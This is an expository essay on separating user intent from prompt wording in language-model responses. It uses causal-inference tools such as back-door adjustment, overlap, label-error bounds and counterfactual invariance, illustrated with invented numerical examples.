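# Separating what users want from how they word it: confounding and identification in language model prompts

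## Why a prompt's wording is a confounded signal

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a large language model, a program that answers text with text. Every prompt contains a request and one particular wording of it. Someone who wants to know the capital of France may type "capital france" or "Hello! Could you please tell me what the capital of France is? Thank you." Suppose the model answers the first with the single word "Paris" and the second with a paragraph that includes some history. The two answers alone don't show whether the model reacted to the courtesy itself or gave a fuller answer because people who write that way tend to want one.

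*Intent* is what the user wants from the model, which nobody observes directly. *Articulation* is how the user expresses that intent, including word choice, tone, length and grammar. An *intent map* is the rule, or the human or automated judge, that assigns each prompt the intent it expresses. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The *response distribution* is the set of probabilities of those answers. To compare two wordings, we should compare their response distributions, because a single answer to each may differ by chance.

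Kunievsky and Evans (2025; revised version at ICML 2026), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, treat this as a problem of causal inference, which distinguishes causes from mere associations. Language models learn from text that people wrote, where small changes of style often go together with the writer's personality, mood or habits of communication, even when the objective stays the same. Kunievsky and Evans therefore call phrasing "a confounded signal" because it mixes what the writer wants with incidental features of how they write. A model trained on such text may learn to associate a superficial cue with a kind of response, and so change its answer even when the user's goal is the same. They then define what it would take for a model to comprehend intent, and split the variance of models' answers into parts. However, they assume the correlation in the training text, since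 their experiments measure models' answers and not the text the models learned from.

### Looking and intervening

*The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), illustrates confounding with ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both increase in hot weather. Temperature is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that their association misstates the effect. Days with low ice cream sales have less crime because most of them are cool, but closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime. Selecting cases, such as the low-sales days, is called *conditioning*, while changing the world, such as by closing the shops, is called *intervening*. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome among cases where X happened to be x. The *do-operator* marks an intervention, so P(Y | do(X = x))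 is the probability of the outcome if someone set X to x for everyone.

Often nobody can intervene, and the question becomes whether records of undisturbed behaviour can stand in for the experiment. In a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, the trouble comes from *back-door paths*: routes between cause and outcome that start with an arrow pointing into the cause, such as sales ← temperature → crime. *Back-door adjustment* closes them. The analyst sorts the cases by the confounder Z, compares outcomes within each group, and averages the results using each group's share of the whole population:

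$$P(Y=y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The formula gives the causal effect when the variables in Z block every back-door path and none of them is an effect of X. The diagram determines whether Z meets these conditions, and it comes from knowledge of the subject rather than from the data.

*Identification* means showing that a causal effect can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. One assumption, which matters a great deal for prompts, is that each group in the comparison contains both treated and untreated cases. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls this positivity, and many others call it *overlap*. If shops sold ice cream only on hot days, there would be no cool days with high sales to compare with cool days with low sales, and the adjustment formula would require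 an average over cases that do not exist. For prompts, overlap requires that each intent occur with each kind of wording often enough to compare them.

### The writer behind the prompt

The diagram for prompts starts with the writer's traits: education, age, first language, experience with chatbots, and current mood. Arrows run from these traits to intent and articulation, from intent and articulation to the prompt, and from the prompt to the answer. There may also be an arrow from intent to articulation, since people tend to use a different tone when asking for a letter of condolence than when asking for a spreadsheet formula. The writer affects the answer only through the prompt, because only the prompt reaches the model.

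Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) drew a similar diagram for human readers in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*. Their running example is whether a consumer complaint would get a quicker response if the writer were polite. Politeness is correlated with topic, brevity and other properties of the text, and a clerk who reads the complaint responds to whatever they perceive in it. Most of the diagram still applies if a language model replaces the clerk.

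There is decent evidence for the arrows that leave the writer, since social standing is associated with both what people ask chatbots and how they word it. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 people about their use of language technology and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots. Participants who placed themselves in the middle or upper part of a ladder of social standing used chatbots more for writing, coding and mathematics, while those near the bottom used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation. Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower group and 18.4 in the upper, and the lower group wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often.

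The length figures are confounded too. Bassignana and colleagues suspect that a wider vocabulary lets upper-class users write shorter prompts, although they found no significant differences in vocabulary diversity. But the groups also ask for different things, and some requests take fewer words, so part of the gap in length may come from differences in intent.

Experience with chatbots probably also affects both how people word their prompts and what they ask about. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that requests had become more indirect and fragmentary, with fewer markers of politeness. They connect the change with users' growing familiarity with the systems, though their comparison doesn't follow individual users over time. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for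 Sociodemographics*, found that people who know language models well bring up immigration policy less often, and the Israel-Palestine conflict more often, than people who do not.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also show how such patterns can mislead. They took real conversations between users and chatbots, added the same set of questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of each, and compared the advice that three models gave. Younger users got slightly lower salary recommendations, but they also talk more about looking for a job, and conversations about job search led to lower recommended salaries whoever the user was. The lower recommendations therefore don't by themselves show that the models worked out users' ages and acted on them. Across the study, conversation topic predicted the advice better than any demographic trait did.

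The gaps between groups were small. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the most distant groups were about 360 dollars apart on average, while individual conversations differed by up to 20,000 dollars. Adding topic to the regressions shrank the influence of demographic features by only about 14 percent on average, so topic leaves much of the group gaps unexplained.

### An invented example

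The figures below are invented to make the arithmetic of confounding easy to follow. Suppose users come to a model with one of two equally common intents, A and B, and word their prompts either tersely or politely. Among users who want A, 80% write tersely, compared with 20% of those who want B.

| Intent | Wording | Mean answer length (words) | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | terse | 100 | 40% |
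| A | polite | 120 | 10% |
| B | terse | 200 | 10% |
| B | polite | 220 | 40% |

Politeness adds 20 words to the response whatever the user wants, and wanting B adds 100 words however the prompt is worded. Users who want B write 80% of the polite prompts and 20% of the terse ones. An analyst whose logs don't record intent would find that polite prompts get 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 220 = 200 words on average and terse prompts get 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. Wording accounts for only 20 words of this 80-word gap. The other 60 arise because the share written by users who want B is 60 percentage points higher among polite prompts, and 0.6 × 100 = 60.

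If the data include a column for intent, back-door adjustment corrects the estimate. Half of all users want A and half want B, so responses would average 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 220 = 170 words if every prompt were polite and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 words if every prompt were terse. The difference of 20 words is the true effect of polite rather than terse wording.

Confounding can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. If the habits are swapped, so that 80% of A-askers are polite and 80% of B-askers are terse, polite prompts average 140 words and terse ones 180. Politeness now seems to shorten answers by 40 words, although it actually lengthens them by 20. The drug trial that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use has the same structure. Adjusted for sex, the recovery rate is 83% with the drug and 78% without it, but the pooled figures make the drug look harmful.

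If instead every A-asker is terse and every B-asker is polite, the logs contain only two kinds of prompt, with answers of 100 and 220 words. The 120-word gap could come entirely from intent, entirely from wording, or from any mixture of the two. Overlap fails because each intent appears with only one wording, so more logs of the same kind would not help.

Real chat logs record the prompt and the reply but not the user's intent, so *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an analysis of how people phrase requests for advice, makes no causal claim. An analyst could have a judge read each prompt and guess the intent, but the guesses have to be very accurate. Suppose that a judge in the invented example gets one intent in ten wrong, equally often for terse and polite prompts. Adjusting for the judge's labels then gives an effect of about 48 words instead of 20. Among the prompts labelled A,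 the polite ones still include many more B-askers than the terse ones, so much of the confounding remains.

Adjusting for the whole text also fails, for a reason Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) explain in *The Confounder Trap*. They study how properties of a document, such as positive sentiment, affect readers. The words that define the property are in the same document as everything the analyst needs to adjust for. A rich numerical summary of the full text captures more of the confounding, but it also reveals which documents have the property, and then no document with the property has a comparable one without it. Adjusting for a prompt's full text likewise means adjusting for its wording, which leaves no terse prompt comparable to a polite one.

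### What an experimenter can set

All of this applies to an analyst who only observes. Experimenters can choose the prompts themselves, and with language models they have an advantage over medical researchers. Nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, which Feder and colleagues, following a long tradition, call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fixed model that retains nothing between sessions nearly removes this problem, because the experimenter can submit one prompt, start a new session, submit the other, and repeat each as often as the budget allows.

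The difference between the two response distributions is the causal effect of replacing one prompt with the other. Users' traits cannot confound this effect because they did not influence the choice of prompt. In the diagram, the experimenter removes every arrow that points into the prompt.

Logs are enough to estimate the effect of one exact prompt if the writer influences the answer only through the text. In that case, P(answer | do(prompt)) equals P(answer | prompt), regardless of who typed the prompt. In commercial products, the answer also depends on stored memories, account details, hidden instructions and the model version. If a user's traits affect any of these inputs, a back-door path opens between the prompt and the answer, which an experimenter can close by holding those inputs fixed.

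An experimenter can measure the effect of replacing one prompt with another, but can't readily attribute that effect to intent or to wording, because neither can be changed alone. For example, "Could you please tell me what the capital of France is?" is more polite than "capital france", but it is also longer, is a full sentence, and may suggest a reader with time for a longer reply. Calling the result "the effect of politeness" therefore requires a further assumption about everything else that changed.

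Political scientists met this difficulty earlier, in experiments on what voters read. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) call a feature of a text a *latent treatment* if an experimenter can change it only by changing the text around it. An attack on an opponent in a campaign advertisement is an example. They show that randomly assigning texts to readers does not identify the effect of such a feature, because other, unmeasured features may vary with it. Researchers need an assumption much like the one they use in observational studies to rule out omitted variables. Fong and Grimmer judged that about two thirds of 29 survey experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019 had designs in which another feature of the text might confound the effect.

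*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives an example in which researchers want to know whether mentioning military service helps a candidate. Two biographies say that the candidate served, but one adds that the army dishonourably discharged him. The researchers code both texts as containing the same treatment, even though voters would be unlikely to react to them the same way.

Intent is harder to check than military service. Anyone can see whether a biography mentions the army, but deciding whether two prompts express the same intent requires an intent map, and reasonable judges may draw it differently. A user who writes "Could you tell me about France's capital?" may want a name or a description. A longer answer follows the user's intent if they want a description, but is a reaction to phrasing if they want only the name, and the experiment gives the same result in either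 case. Kunievsky and Evans concede that where their own paraphrases slightly alter the framing or the level of detail, some of what they attribute to articulation may reflect a small change of intent.

### Correlations among users and correlations in the model

Two correlations between wording and intent have come up so far, and they call for different remedies. The first exists among the people who send prompts. In the invented example, B-askers tend to be polite, which biases the analyst's comparison by 60 words. An experimenter can remove this correlation by assigning the wording at random within each intent.

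The other correlation was in the training text, and the model's parameters reflect it. Randomly assigning wording does not remove its influence. Suppose polite questions in the training text tended to receive longer replies, and this is why the model adds 20 words to its answers to polite prompts. The experiment will correctly detect this increase, which is a real effect of the prompt on the answer. The confounding occurred earlier, when the model learned from writers who differed in both how polite they were and what they wanted.

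Feder and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patients' records at several hospitals. Some hospitals see the condition more often than others, and each has its own standard phrases and formatting. The classifier therefore learns to use formatting to predict the diagnosis, which helps on records from the same hospitals but leads to errors at a new one. The hospital confounds style and diagnosis in the training data, just as a writer's traits may confound style and intent in a language model's training text.

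Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, deliberately created a link between grammar and subject area. They further trained the openly available OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, giving each subject area its own grammatical pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had the familiar pattern. Replacing key words with their antonyms, which destroys the meaning but keeps the pattern, lowered accuracy only to 93%. Using the pattern of a different subject area lowered it to 40%.

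Grammar explained only part of the model's performance. When Shaib and colleagues filled the familiar pattern with random words, the same model got only 13% right, although in their most striking example, a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answered "France". Subject area is also not quite the same as intent, and a sentence pattern is only one part of articulation. The main limitation is that the correlation in this training set was perfect by design. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn such links, and that the links persisted at all three model sizes tested, but it does not measure how strong they are in ordinary training text. Shaib and colleagues did find signs of the same behaviour in models they had not trained, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

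A learned link between wording and answer can be useful. In the invented population, when a polite prompt is so vague that its content fits A and B equally well, the odds are four to one that its writer wants B. A model that leans towards B will serve most of these writers well, but it will serve the one in five who want A badly.

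## What would have to hold to separate intent from wording

An experimenter who swaps one prompt for another learns how the swap affects the answers, but needs further assumptions to attribute the difference to intent or to wording. Pryzant and colleagues worked out a set of these assumptions for human readers, such as a clerk handling a polite complaint. Their theory distinguishes what a writer means to convey from what a reader perceives. This gap becomes the main difficulty when the reader is a language model.

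### What the writer means and what the reader perceives

T is 1 if the writer intends a text to have some property, such as politeness, and 0 if not. Z is everything else the writer conveys, such as the topic. T and Z both shape the text, W. T̃ is whether the reader perceives the property, and Z̃ is what else the reader perceives in the text. The outcome Y, here the time a company takes to respond, depends on these perceptions.

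Someone who advises complainants would want to know the *writer's effect*, the average change in Y from telling writers to be polite:

$$\psi^{\text{writer}} = E[Y; do(T=1)] - E[Y; do(T=0)]$$

A file of past complaints doesn't identify this effect, because Z is a confounder and nobody has recorded all of it. The *reader's effect* replaces T with T̃: it is the change in Y from altering whether the reader perceives politeness. The first theorem of Pryzant and colleagues shows that the two effects are equal, and that an analyst can compute them from texts, perceptions and outcomes, if three assumptions hold:

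- The text accounts for all confounding between the reader's perception and the outcome. A clerk who had also spoken to the complainant by phone would break this assumption, because the call could affect both how polite the letter seems and how fast the company responds.
- The reader perceives the property exactly when the writer intends it, so T = T̃.
- Whatever else the reader perceives in a text, there is some chance that the text seems polite and some chance that it does not, and neither chance falls below a fixed positive number. This is overlap.

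The effect is then

$$\psi = E_W\big[E(Y \mid \tilde T=1, f(W)) - E(Y \mid \tilde T=0, f(W))\big]$$

where f(W) is a summary of the text that contains everything the reader uses apart from the property itself. The formula is back-door adjustment again, with f(W) in the role that temperature played for ice cream and crime.

### Mistakes in the labels

Analysts rarely know what a reader perceived, so they label texts with a classifier or a word list, and some labels are wrong. Among texts with the same f(W), let ε₀ be the share of texts labelled polite that the reader did not perceive as polite, and let ε₁ be the share of texts labelled not polite that the reader did perceive as polite. The second theorem shows that the effect estimated from the labels in that group is the true effect multiplied by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁.

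In the invented population of A-askers and B-askers, wanting B adds 100 words to the answer. Suppose again that a judge gets one intent in ten wrong. Four in five terse prompts come from A-askers, so 30.8% of the terse prompts that the judge labels B come from A-askers, while 2.7% of those labelled A come from B-askers. The estimated effect of intent is therefore 100 × (1 − 0.308 − 0.027), or about 67 words instead of the true 100. Polite prompts give the same estimate, with the two error rates swapped.

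Errors shrink the estimate in this way only if the analyst adjusts for f(W), the labels are better than chance (ε₀ + ε₁ below 1), and the property changes the outcome in the same direction in every text. Suppose politeness lengthens half of the answers by 20 words and shortens the other half by 10, so the true average effect is +5 words. If ε₀ + ε₁ is 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, the estimate is (8 − 9)/2, or −0.5 words, which has the wrong sign.

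The theorem also doesn't cover errors in the variable the analyst adjusts for. The judge's errors that shrank the estimated effect of intent from 100 words to 67 inflated the estimated effect of politeness from 20 words to 48 when intent was the confounder. Researchers who adjust for guessed intents when studying wording therefore can't assume their estimates are conservative.

Pryzant and colleagues tested their method on Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. After adjusting for the text and improving the labels, their estimates were off by 0.37 points on average, while a plain comparison was off by 3.58. In a deliberately hard case, the true effect was −15.0 points. Adjusting only for product type gave +6.3, and the full method gave +0.5, which is closer but still implies almost no effect. No method did well once the labels were less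 than 80% accurate. The true effect is unknown for their other test, which used real complaints to a US financial regulator. There, the estimated effect of politeness on getting a timely response rose from 3.0 to 10.3 percent as the adjustment became more thorough.

### A language model as the reader

The assumption about confounding is easier to defend for a model than for the clerk, because the researcher has every word of the prompt and can hold the model's other inputs fixed.

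The theorem also requires that T = T̃, where T is what the user wants from a prompt and T̃ is the intent the model infers. A test of intent comprehension is meant to find out whether the two agree. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes one such test, in which researchers collect prompts, some of them designed to share an intent, and measure how much the model's average response changes when the intent changes. If they assumed that T = T̃, they would be assuming the result. The theorem can therefore identify the effect of users' intent only for a model that is already known to read intent correctly.

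Suppose a model writes 100 more words when it infers B than when it infers A, but infers the wrong intent for one in five requests of each kind. The users' actual intent then changes the length of the answer by only 60 words on average. A model that recognises every request but adapts its length less could produce the same 60-word difference. So could a model that recognises every request and adapts by 100 words, if the judge labelling intent mislabelled some requests. The answers alone don't distinguish these cases.

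In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) extend their method to readers who perceive the same text differently. They use the feature actually present in the text as an *instrument*, a variable that shifts the perception and affects the outcome only through that perception. This requires a record of what each reader perceived, and researchers who study people can ask them. Researchers can also ask a model what the user wants, but its answer is also an output that may depend on the wording.

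A more modest target does not require T = T̃. The researcher assigns the intent, writes prompts that express it, and measures how the responses change, counting any misreading by the model as part of the effect. This still requires a trustworthy intent map and some control over everything else in the prompt.

### Overlap within a single text

For anyone who still wants to adjust for the text, f(W) has to contain everything else that affects the outcome and yet leave the property uncertain. Neubrander and colleagues put a number on this conflict. The *propensity score* e(W) is the probability that a text has the property, given its summary. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach when it predicts the property from the summary, and let α be a margin that the researcher chooses. Then

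$$\Pr(\alpha \le e(W) \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

If a text's score lies between α and 1 − α, even the best classifier misclassifies it with probability at least α. If a share s of all texts lies in that band, those texts contribute at least sα to the error rate R, so s can't exceed R/α.

If the error rate R is 0.01 and the margin is 0.1, at most 10% of the texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If R is 0.001, at most 1% do. For each text outside that range, at least nine in ten texts with the same summary fall on the same side, so the analyst has few or no texts on the other side for comparison. R can't be observed directly, but any trained classifier's error on new texts estimates an upper limit for it, so a very accurate classifier is a warning sign.

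A summary can predict the property this accurately for two reasons. The real confounders may predict it equally well, as when everyone who asks for A writes tersely. The population then lacks overlap, and no summary can restore it. Or the summary may predict the property better than the real confounders could, because it has picked up the property directly. This second problem is likely with prompts. A summary produced by a modern language model would distinguish requests for a condolence letter from requests for a spreadsheet formula with almost no errors, leaving no prompts that differ in intent but match in everything else.

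Neubrander and colleagues propose *masking*, which means deleting the words that define the property before computing the summary. If the remaining text contains no information about the property beyond what the real confounders contain, overlap is as good as it would be with the confounders themselves. They tested this on simulated documents, summarising each by its mix of topics. Without masking, 99.98% of the documents had scores outside 0.1 to 0.9, and masking reduced this to 1.7%. Removing all information about the property from the finished summary also restored overlap, but it removed the information about confounders too, and the estimate returned to the unadjusted difference.

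The guarantee holds when the defining words are deleted. Deletion would disrupt the word order that a language model relies on, so for language models Neubrander and colleagues replace those words with placeholders before training. The number and position of the placeholders can still reveal the property. Even so, in semi-simulated tests with Amazon reviews, the method kept 87% to 98% of the documents in the usable range, compared with 2% to 6% for a competing method that used the full text.

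For prompts, masking might work for a narrow feature such as courtesy words, since an analyst can list "please", "hello" and "thank you". Length and grammar can't be reduced to a list of words. Intent is even harder to mask because the words that express it are the request, so removing "capital of France" from the question leaves nothing to answer. Some words can also affect both tone and intent. For example, "briefly" can set a tone and ask for a short answer. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that words defining the property may also carry information needed for the adjustment.

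Other methods try to learn a summary that omits the property. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes a two-stage procedure that first learns a representation with enough information to handle confounding and discards the rest. Imai and Nakamura start from the internal numbers a language model uses to generate a text. These numbers determine the whole text, including the property, so the analyst can't adjust for them directly. Imai and Nakamura instead train a smaller summary to predict the outcome and calculate propensity scores from that summary.

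Their key assumption, *separability*, is that someone could change the property without changing the other relevant features, and that those features don't themselves change with the property. Imai and Nakamura point out that having a language model write the texts doesn't guarantee this, because the model has learned which concepts go together and may change several at once.

### Edits that change several things at once

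Experimenters who write both versions of a prompt don't have to find comparable texts in a log, but they still have to know what they changed. For instance, to change a patient's gender in a medical question, a researcher can alter a line that states the gender or replace the pronouns throughout. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every such edit is a *compound treatment*, which combines the variable of interest with the particular words used to express it. The researcher knows exactly which tokens changed, but not all the ways the change affects how the model interprets the prompt.

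Epidemiologists have long faced this problem with treatments that come in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding as an example. Among mothers who start, some continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some supplement with other food, so "starting breastfeeding" may affect an infant's weight in different ways. The assumption that all versions have the same effect is called *treatment variation irrelevance*. When it fails, the effect of the treatment has no single value until researchers specify the version.

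Yang and colleagues take three possible responses from this literature. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, for example by studying the effect of putting "please" at the start of a request instead of the effect of politeness in general. Or the researcher can express politeness in many ways and show that the effect stays about the same. If neither works, the researcher can look for conditions under which an average over the versions is still meaningful. Yang and colleagues choose the average and compare it with the effect of harmless paraphrases. They accept that it describes the particular edits they used, not the underlying variable.

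Averages can mislead too. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a treatment adds up several smaller ones, the weights on their separate effects are not unique and can be negative, even if everything is assigned at random. For example, a courtesy score might count polite phrases. If the prompts that score one contain "please", and those that score two contain a greeting and a thank-you but no "please", then the step from one to two subtracts the effect of "please" from the effect of the other two phrases. Answers could therefore get shorter as the score rises, even if every phrase makes them longer.

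### Features that travel together

Writing many polite prompts doesn't help separate the effect of politeness from that of length if all of them are also longer. Fong and Grimmer found this problem in experiments on voters and call it *aliasing*. Researchers can count the features that come with politeness, such as length, as part of its effect, or try to remove them.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, include them. Their *natural effect* compares texts that have an attribute with texts that lack it, each with the other features that usually accompany them. They reason that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so an effect of optimism without the emotion would be hard to interpret. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, turn to the *isolated effect*, which changes only the attribute, or *focal* language,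 and averages over one fixed distribution of the remaining, *non-focal* language. In the notation of their definition, a is the attribute, aᶜ the rest of the text and P* the distribution that the researcher chooses:

$$\tau^* = E_{a^c \sim P^*}\big[Y(a=1, a^c) - Y(a=0, a^c)\big]$$

Another invented example shows how far these quantities can differ. All the prompts express the same intent, and half of them are polite.

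| Wording | Mean answer to short prompts (words) | Mean answer to long prompts (words) | Share of prompts that are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 100 | 130 | 20% |
| polite | 120 | 130 | 80% |

Answers average 128 words for polite prompts and 106 for plain ones, so the natural effect of politeness is 22 words. The isolated effect depends on the mix of short and long prompts, because politeness adds 20 words to answers to short prompts and none to answers to long ones. It is 10 words with the mix among all prompts, half of which are long, and 4 words with the mix among polite prompts, 80% of which are long. All three figures are correct, and a report of "the effect of politeness" that doesn't name the mix could mean any of them.

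To estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, the analyst needs a summary of the non-focal language, and any summary leaves something out. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error:

$$|\text{bias}|^2 \le \sigma^2 \nu^2 C_Y^2 C_D^2$$

Here σ² measures how badly the attribute and the summary together predict the outcome, and ν² grows as propensity scores approach 0 or 1. The researcher sets the two C terms by judging how much the omitted language could matter. A richer summary usually lowers σ² and raises ν², which is the same conflict between confounding and overlap. A researcher can use the bound to calculate how strong an omission would have to be to overturn a result, but not to find out whether such an omission exists.

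Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, choose the distribution of texts as part of the question. In their example, an instructor wants a course description that attracts students. Almost no exact description recurs in the university's records, so the effect of one exact text can't be estimated, and no university would want to give every course the same description. They therefore score each description for a feature such as formality and compare the effect of making high-scoring descriptions more common with that of making low-scoring ones more common. They keep the score away from 0 and 1, which builds overlap into the definition. They also restrict the search to features the instructor can change, since she can reword the description of a statistics course but not change its subject to organic chemistry. Advice on prompting is similarly limited to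 how users ask, because it has to take what they want as given.

### Invariance to wording

The strictest form of insensitivity to wording is *counterfactual invariance*, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues define in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) for programs that predict a label from a text. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if some irrelevant factor had taken the value z and nothing else had differed. A predictor f is invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values. For prompts, z is the articulation, and f(X) can stand for the model's response distribution. Invariance then implies *consistency*, meaning that prompts with the same intent get the same response distribution. It does not guarantee *sensitivity*, meaning that different intents get different distributions, because a model that answers "Paris" to every prompt is also invariant.

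Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′), so Veitch and colleagues derived patterns that an invariant predictor must show in the data that do exist. The pattern depends on which way the causes run:

- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of z among cases with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and z and the label share a common cause but nobody selected the cases by them, the predictions must be independent of z overall.
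- If the text causes the label, and selection of cases links z to the label without a common cause, independence must again hold among cases with the same label. This case also requires that the part of the text unaffected by z would be enough to predict the label if the selection were absent.

Intent causes the prompt, so the relevant pattern is independence between response and wording within each intent. Requiring independence across all prompts would be a mistake, because even a model that ignores wording can fail that test. If such a model gives A-askers 100 words and B-askers 200, polite prompts in the invented population would still get 180 words on average and terse ones 120, because most polite prompts come from B-askers and most terse ones from A-askers.

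The correct pattern is necessary but not sufficient. Within one intent, politeness might lengthen some answers and shorten others, leaving the overall spread of lengths unchanged even though rewording any single prompt would change its answer. An experimenter can check for this by rewording individual prompts without changing their intent.

Paired texts can also, in principle, reveal which part of a text is content. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove this for data such as images. They start with pairs in which one item is an altered copy of the other, and call whatever stays the same *content* and whatever may change *style*. A suitably trained program then recovers all of the content and nothing else, up to a relabelling that loses no information, if these conditions hold:

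- Both items in a pair have exactly the same content.
- Every aspect of style has some chance of changing, though not necessarily by itself.
- A smooth, reversible process turns content and style into the observed item, so that the item determines both.
- The underlying values vary continuously, and practically every combination of content and style can occur.
- The researcher knows how many dimensions the content has.

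These conditions allow content to influence style but not the reverse, which suits prompts because what people want affects how they ask. Several of the other conditions suit prompts less well. One requires continuous quantities, which words are not, although von Kügelgen and colleagues expect their results to hold more broadly. Reversibility would require every prompt to fit exactly one intent, but "Could you tell me about France's capital?" fits two. Formality counts as content if the paraphraser never varies it, and if some paraphrases slightly change the request, the part that changed counts as style.

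Their experiments with computer-generated images suggest that surface edits can easily fall short. When they distorted the colours of finished images, the program scored only 0.42 out of 1 at recovering the type of object. Combining colour distortion with random cropping raised the score to at least 0.97. When they instead changed the hues of the objects and lights before producing the image, the score was 1.00. A paraphrase resembles an edit to a finished image because it changes the text without guaranteeing that the intent stays the same.

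### A checklist for prompt experiments

An experiment that aims to tell intent from wording needs five things.

1. The researcher assigns intent independently of wording. Every request should appear in every style under study, so that condolence letters don't get all the courtesy and spreadsheet formulas all the brevity. This also creates overlap. Some combinations will look unnatural, and the answers to them show how the model treats prompts that users seldom write.

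2. Each intent has several wordings. With one wording per intent, any difference between intents includes the difference between their wordings. A style needs several versions as well, because an effect that appears with "please" may vanish with "I would be grateful if".

3. The judgements that two prompts express the same intent are valid. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* warns that no single scheme for sorting texts is correct for every purpose, and that researchers who develop a scheme on the same data they analyse can mistake noise for an effect. It recommends developing the scheme on one part of the data and estimating effects on another. For prompts, this means settling the intent map before looking at the answers to the test prompts. Otherwise a judge may decide that two prompts must have meant different things because the model answered them differently.

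4. The researcher states the distribution of wordings. Equal weights for every paraphrase suit a controlled comparison, while weights taken from real users describe what those users would experience. A paraphrasing program has its own habits, and its output may match neither.

5. The outcome measure does not depend on the wording. Models often repeat phrases from the prompt, so a measure of similarity between answers can register a change when the substance is identical. A grader who sees a polite prompt may also score the answer more kindly. For a factual question, the researcher can hide the prompt from the grader and record only which city the answer names.

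## When wording would reveal intent perfectly

Experimenters need these precautions because people word the same intent differently and sometimes use similar wording for different intents. Kunievsky and Evans write that if phrasing instead "perfectly reveals intent and carries no noise", models would "trivially satisfy" their definition of intent comprehension, but this claim is about half true.

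### Three versions of the definition

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, the revised version of their paper, starts with an exact definition. Let τ be the true intent map, so that τ(p) is the intent of prompt p, and let π(· | p) be the model's response distribution for that prompt. A model comprehends intent if every pair of prompts p and q meets two requirements:

- *Consistency*: if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q).
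- *Sensitivity*: if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q).

Exact equality is so strict that a model fails if one wording of "How much is 1+2?" makes it slightly more likely to write "three" instead of "3". Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a practical version, in which an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and assigns a value to each answer. Only the distributions of these values have to match or differ, so an evaluator can ignore the difference between "three" and "3" by giving them the same value.

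Less detailed scoring makes the consistency requirement easier to pass and the sensitivity requirement harder. Suppose the evaluator records only whether an answer names a city. A model that correctly answers questions about the capitals of France and Spain then gets the same score on both, so it passes consistency but fails sensitivity.

The most lenient version adds a tolerance, ε, and a measure of distance between distributions. Prompts with the same intent must produce value distributions at most ε apart, and prompts with different intents must produce distributions more than ε apart. Raising ε makes consistency easier but sensitivity harder. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time to one wording of a question, 76% to another wording, and 78% to a different question. This model fails at every tolerance, because the two wordings are 6 points apart while the second wording is only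 2 points from the different question. If the distance also limits how far average answers can differ, and answers are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, wording accounts for at most ε²/2 of the variance.

None of these versions requires correct answers. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which could give the same outdated answer about 2023 however the user phrases the question. A model that always swapped the capitals of France and Spain would also satisfy every version.

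### What perfect revelation requires

The phrase "perfectly reveals intent and carries no noise" combines two conditions, which information theory can express separately. If I is the intent and P the prompt, the *conditional entropy* H(I|P) measures how uncertain the intent remains, on average, to someone who has read the prompt:

$$H(I \mid P) = -\sum_{p} P(p) \sum_{i} P(i \mid p) \log_2 P(i \mid p)$$

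H(I|P) is the uncertainty about the intent for someone who knows the prompt. It is zero when every prompt fits exactly one intent, which makes the wording *decodable*. H(P|I) is the uncertainty about the prompt for someone who knows the intent, and it is zero when everyone who wants the same thing writes the same prompt. If both are zero, the wording is *one-to-one*. In the invented population where 80% of A-askers write tersely and 80% of B-askers write politely, both quantities are 0.72 bits if only tone varies, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

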